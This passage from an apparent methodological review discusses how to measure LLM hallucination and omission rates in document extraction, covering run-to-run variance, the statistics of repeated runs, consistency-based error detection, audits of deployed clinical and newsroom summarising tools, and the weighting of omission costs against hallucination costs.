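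Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that actually ran at temperature zero. It changed its verdict on 4 of 70 prompts when queried through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the same verdict within a day but changed one or two verdicts overnight, so a one-day test would have shown no changes.

The variation at temperature zero comes from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds up numbers. The resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) sent identical requests 20 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical when the server handled one request at a time, but differed in 4 of 12 test conditions when it was also handling other traffic.

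Suzuki removed the effect with an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, by using software whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped. With eight senders at once, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With this feature turned off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on 5. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. Suzuki also points out that identical outputs can still be wrong.

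A fixed random seed is meant to make the model repeat the same random choices, so five runs with one seed may produce the same output five times. But in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), DeepSeek V3's extractions from Italian tax judgments varied even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Researchers who want to measure variation should use the settings that users will have, and a new seed for every run.

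Averages can hide variation between runs. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra filled in 28,257 fields three times. Precision and recall hardly changed, but with the simpler of two methods, 11.6% of the fields, or about 3,300, got different answers across runs. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), overall rates were also fairly stable across three runs, but only 51% to 72% of 96 clinical trial documents had the same outcome each time. A published omission rate can therefore be reproducible even if the results for a particular document are not.

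How much an answer varies between runs depends mostly on the question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered each of 44 questions about one paper eight times. The answers' average similarity was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.66 over all questions. Oami and colleagues found a comparable gap in the sepsis studies, where the models gave consistent results across three sessions for 76% to 91% of background fields but only 45% to 66% of outcome fields.

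### Why repeats don't count as new documents

A measured omission rate is uncertain because another run would give a different result and because another set of documents would be easier or harder. With *D* documents and *K* runs on each, the variance of the average is:

- variance = between-document variance ÷ D + run variance ÷ (D × K)

Extra runs reduce only the second term, which reflects variation between runs on the same document. Suppose the true omission rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across documents, and repeated runs on one document have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average, and it shows how far that average typically is from the true one.

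| Documents | Runs on each | Queries | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.8 |

Increasing the number of runs per document from 1 to 10 barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of documents reduces it much more. A researcher who treated 10 runs on each of 20 documents as 200 separate documents would report a standard error of 0.8 instead of 2.3, and a confidence interval almost three times too narrow.

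In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both variance terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating each run as a new problem made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. These results may not apply to documents, and a higher temperature would increase the run variance, but researchers can estimate both terms for their own task from two or three runs per document.

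Repetition is still worthwhile when documents are expensive. An expert may need hours to make a reference set, while another run costs very little. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs as:

- K = √[(run variance × cost per document) ÷ (between-document variance × cost per run)]

If a document costs 100 times as much as a run, the figures in the example give √(36 × 100 ÷ 100), or 6 runs. Using three runs would make the standard error only about 1% larger for the same money.

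Repeated runs also help more when a researcher compares two models on the same documents. A difficult document raises both models' omission rates, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels much of its effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such paired comparisons, the variation between runs is usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, a researcher who ignores the pairing and runs each model once can distinguish two models only if they differ by about 11 points. Pairing the answers and averaging many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

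Items in the same document aren't independent either. In the sensor study, six of the seven missed sensors came from one paper. If *m* is the number of items per document and *ρ* measures how strongly errors in the same document go together, the variance of the rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 specifications of 50 requirements each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 requirements carry as much information as about 170 independent ones.

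According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), adding items, prompt wordings or repetitions averages out random variation but does not reduce the error that comes from choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method. Liu and colleagues' findings still depended on the choice of judge, even with 684,000 judgments.

### When no errors appear

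A test that finds no hallucinations doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent items is (1 − r)^n. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

- (1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In the breast cancer study, nobody found a hallucination in GPT-5's 75 free-text answers, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. To show that a rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 independent items without an error.

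The rule applies only to independent trials. Suppose a model extracts 10 specifications 10 times each and never invents anything. Because only 10 specifications were tested, up to about 26% of all specifications could still contain something that regularly causes a hallucination, such as an ambiguous table, not the 3% obtained by treating all 100 runs as independent. (The 26% comes from the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for such small numbers.) Roig's eight runs per probe likewise showed how consistently the models answered those probes, but did not add any probes.

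Repeated queries are the right sample for estimating how often the result for a particular document would change, but five runs are too few to estimate this precisely. Suzuki notes that five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Several methods for detecting hallucinations rely on differences between runs. They assume that a model that has found a value in the document will keep giving it, while one that is guessing will give different answers. A common version is semantic entropy. A program collects several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

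- entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × natural logarithm of that share)

If ten runs all give a maximum inlet pressure of 6 bar, the entropy is 0. If five give 6 bar, three give 16 bar and two give 10 bar, the entropy is 1.03, and a person should check the specification.

Agreement between runs does provide useful information. In another test, Romanov and colleagues had seven models judge whether 10 papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria, with five runs per model. They compared the majority answers with two reviewers' answers, excluding cases where the reviewers disagreed.

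| Split among five runs | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2% |

Even one dissenting run was a strong warning that the answer might be wrong. But 6.8% of unanimous answers were still wrong by the reviewers' standard, and a person who checked only the disputed answers would have missed all of these.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated errors in older models that answered science and trivia questions from memory. They called an error self-consistent if the original response and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. They scored each detection method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied between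 samples and 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors.

Part of this failure follows from the definition of entropy. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, even when the answer is wrong. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so their entropy can be higher than that of a consistent error, which is why some scores were below 50%. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, this kind of check will miss a growing share of their errors.

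In extraction, a model can repeat an error for reasons that don't change between runs. The document may have a misleading table heading, PDF conversion may have lost a decimal point, or the model may tend to list a non-return valve for every pump. Comparing runs would have exposed the change to Highway 2, but five runs that all returned "Portuguese" would have seemed to confirm the error.

Such errors were common in the calcium study. On average, the model got about 11% of fields wrong per run, and it got 4.4% wrong in all five runs. So about 40% of the errors in a typical run were in fields the model never got right, although the wrong value may have differed from run to run.

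A second model is more likely to expose a repeated error than another run of the same model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in 9.6% of cases. In Romanov and colleagues' test with the reporting criteria, a vote among five models agreed with the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. The advantage may be smaller when a document is hard for every model, as in the study of knee-ligament surgery, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to fail on the same fields.

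Comparing runs is least useful for finding omissions, because an item missing from every run produces no disagreement to investigate. Of the 55 eligible records that GPT-5.4 missed in its first screening run, 40 (73%) were also missing from the second. In the sepsis studies, Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 28% of the outcome fields right but gave consistent results for 57%, so it must have repeated an error in at least roughly 29% of the fields. Most of its errors were missing values. An item that appears in only some runs may be a hallucination or a true requirement that is hard to find, and the only way to tell is to check the document.

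## Audits of tools in use and the cost of each kind of error

In most of the studies so far, researchers queried models directly, using prompts and documents they chose. Hospitals and newsrooms mostly use finished products, in which the supplier picks the model, writes the prompt and decides how much of each document the model receives. An audit tests the finished product as its users receive it.

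### A summarising tool in seven hospitals

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues audited Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' records inside the software that hospital staff already use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes their August 2026 preprint. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system, and the researchers estimate that 11.79% of the facts in the summaries were hallucinated.

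That figure comes from an AI detector that splits each summary into single facts and checks them. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, tested it against doctors' judgments on 5 more, and ran it on the other 671. Those 671 summaries contained 40,452 facts, about 60 each, so the detector flagged about 7 facts per summary on average.

In the five test summaries, the detector and the doctors agreed on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. Assuming the detector errs equally often elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms and nearer 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to narrow this range. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but some may be distortions, such as a real drug with the wrong dose.

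On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital staff often copy text from one day's note into the next, so a few notes can contain most of what a summary needs, but the unused notes may still contain the only mention of an allergy. The 5.8% figure is therefore not an omission rate, which can only be measured against a reference set.

The researchers also had the tool write 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the second versions had the same meaning as the first. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification, which is too much trust if the detector is even roughly right.

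### What doctors do with the drafts

Audits can also show whether users correct a tool's errors, which a test of the model alone can't. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot of another tool in Epic's software, on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, so editing rates alone would have been a misleading measure of the drafts' quality.

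A pilot at Stanford had a more favourable result. Every morning for ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a draft summary for each of their patients (Stanford University, 2026). They could ignore the drafts. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded. TechTarget reports that the researchers found a low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings. These doctors chose which drafts to use, so the result may not apply to a hospital that files drafts automatically.

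### Three tools and 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products on a journalist's task. They collected 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, and repeated them with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers and the other two tools gave 15 each. They ran the tests in July and August 2025 on versions that are now out of date.

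Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Tool | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinations per affected response | Total hallucinations | Average over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 | 24 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
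| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 | 6 | 0.4 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but the table uses the counts from the methods section. That gives a total of 36 hallucinations, consistent with the paper's statement that the 5 most serious made up 14%.

Gemini and ChatGPT had the same number of responses containing hallucinations, but Gemini produced four times as many hallucinations in total. Because the errors cluster within responses, one false statement is a good reason to check the rest of the response closely.

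Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its use of citations and advise newsrooms to prefer tools that attribute their claims. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The tools also differed in their models and how they searched the documents, so citations may not be the reason for NotebookLM's lower rate.

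The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added interpretation, such as describing an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it supported that. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. The equivalent in a pump specification would be to report a supplier's claim of two years without maintenance as an established property of the pump.

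### Severity in clinical notes

Neither audit gives an omission rate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both omissions and hallucinations and graded their severity. They worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes, and started from its existing prompts. In 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, they used GPT-4, which has long been superseded, to produce 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations.

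Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Divided by | 12,999 sentences in notes | 49,590 sentences in transcripts |
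| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, including many that no doctor would write down, which keeps it low.

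Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect a patient's care. This is true of a single error, since a hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major. But omissions were so much more common in a typical note that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. These totals are a better guide to which problem to fix first.

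The overall rates don't describe any one product, because they average over prompts the company kept and prompts it abandoned. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note. Compared with an earlier prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. That experiment accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 written by clinicians, who hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

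In one of the two best experiments, the 25 notes had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and in the other they had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The researchers describe this as better than human performance. However, they picked these two results after seeing all of them, and most of the experiments used the same consultations, so a fair test would need new consultations.

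Real records may be harder for models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, while 33% had no errors. These rates are per summary, so they look much worse than 1.47% of sentences. The errors were mostly mild, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 out of 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

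### What audits lack

Audits study real users working with real documents. They have shown that one tool processed a twentieth of the record and that residents left errors in polished drafts, problems that benchmarks rarely reveal. But auditors usually have no reference set, so they measure hallucinations far more often than omissions.

Samples also tend to be small when people do the checking. Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses were affected, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The hospital audit was much larger, but only because a program did the checking, and the evidence that the program was reliable came from only five summaries.

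A supplier can also change a product's model or prompt without telling its users. Hagar and colleagues could name the subscription they used but couldn't see or set the temperature. An audit published a year later may describe a product that no longer exists, in which case nobody can rerun it. Auditors who save every output at least let others check the scoring.

### Whether omissions do more harm

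Reiter argues that omissions are a very important problem in practice but are neglected in research. If a patient tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time and the summary leaves it out, the next doctor may miss the diagnosis. The neglect seems to be getting worse. Reiter found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission in a collection of language-processing papers from early 2024, and the gap was much larger in the 2025 conference papers. A reader's comment on the post adds that many health systems treat undocumented care as care that never happened, so a gap in the record can mean that a hospital loses payment or has a weaker defence in court.

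Reiter's main evidence is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists had rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each of 4,249 possible actions. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors.

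Reiter writes that models gave potentially seriously harmful advice in 23% of cases, which is close to the worst model's rate (22.2%). The best model's rate was about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, but they would have made up 63.9% for a program that chose actions at random, because the cases offered more chances for a severe omission than for a severe wrong action. Among harmful errors of all severities, only half were omissions.

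These omissions also differ from those in extraction because they are errors of medical judgment, such as not recommending a blood test, rather than failures to include a fact from the source text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a 2026 revision that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. The study is good evidence that omissions can cause serious harm, but it can't show how often omissions from extracted lists do.

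Other medical tests also find more omissions than errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports an omission rate of 10.1% and an error rate of 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models scored higher for harm from what they left out than for harm from what they said. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but the judge was also an Opus model.

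### The case for penalising invention more

Some researchers instead penalise hallucinations more heavily than omissions. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 questions about real software projects and used detailed rubrics of this kind to mark the answers of 20 models. One question is whether two ways of looking up a value in a table differ. An answer loses one point if it doesn't address this and two if it wrongly denies any difference.

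Such a rule makes sense because a programmer may build on a false answer, whereas an incomplete one may lead them to ask again. A false entry also damages trust in the correct ones, since the reader can't tell them apart. Asgari and colleagues' finding that hallucinations were 2.6 times as likely to be major supports a penalty of roughly this size, at least for clinical notes.

The argument is weaker for a long list, because readers who can't tell that something is missing won't ask for more. Wu and colleagues have the same worry about doctors who trust a system's medical advice.

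### When cost decides the ranking

Suppose two tools extract the requirements from the same pump specification. Tool A makes 5 omissions and 1 hallucination, and tool B makes 1 omission and 4 hallucinations. If a hallucination does as much harm as *c* omissions, the total harm, measured in omissions, is 5 + *c* for A and 1 + 4*c* for B. The totals are equal when *c* = 4/3, so A is better only if a hallucination does more harm than about 1.33 omissions.

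| Cost of a hallucination, in omissions | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 1.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 | Equal |
| 2 (as in the rubric's lookup question) | 7 | 9 | A |

For any two tools where one omits more and the other hallucinates more, the break-even cost is:

- break-even cost = difference in omissions ÷ difference in hallucinations

If one tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better however the two kinds are weighted. The same arithmetic applies to harm scores. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission, while Mistral Large scored 0.86 and 0.61. Mistral Large is better on omission alone, but GPT-5.2 is better overall if harm by commission counts for more than about half as much as harm by omission.

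A single cost per omission assumes that all omissions are equally bad. In their revision, Wu and colleagues instead weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24, and use the same weights for omissions and wrong actions. Applied to a reference set, this gives:

- weighted omission rate = total weight of omitted items ÷ total weight of all items in the reference set

Suppose 2 of the specification's 12 requirements are severe if missed, such as the maximum inlet pressure, and the other 10 are mild, such as the paint colour. With a weight of 24 for each severe requirement and 1 for each mild one, the total weight is 2 × 24 + 10 × 1 = 58. If tool A's 5 omissions are all mild, its ordinary omission rate is 42%, but its weighted rate is 5/58, or 9%. If tool B omits only the inlet pressure, its ordinary rate is 8%, but its weighted rate is 24/58, or 41%, so weighting reverses the ranking of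 the two tools.

The severity weights are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because slightly different weights hardly changed the ranking of the models, but that doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Experts should at least assign each item's severity before they see any model's output, so that they can't favour the items a particular model found.

The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone catches it:

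- expected cost = number of errors × chance that each survives review × harm if it survives

If an uncorrected hallucination does five times as much harm as an omission and nobody reviews the list, tool A is clearly better. If an engineer looks up every item in the specification and removes 80% of the hallucinations but finds none of the omissions, each hallucination the tool produces does on average 5 × 0.2 = 1 times as much harm as an omission. This is below the break-even ratio of 1.33, so tool B is better.

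The engineer's time adds to the cost of each false item, but it usually costs far less than a missing pressure limit. The 80% figure is doubtful because the residents at NYU Langone left more errors in the drafts that needed less editing. A company can measure its own figure by planting false items in practice lists.
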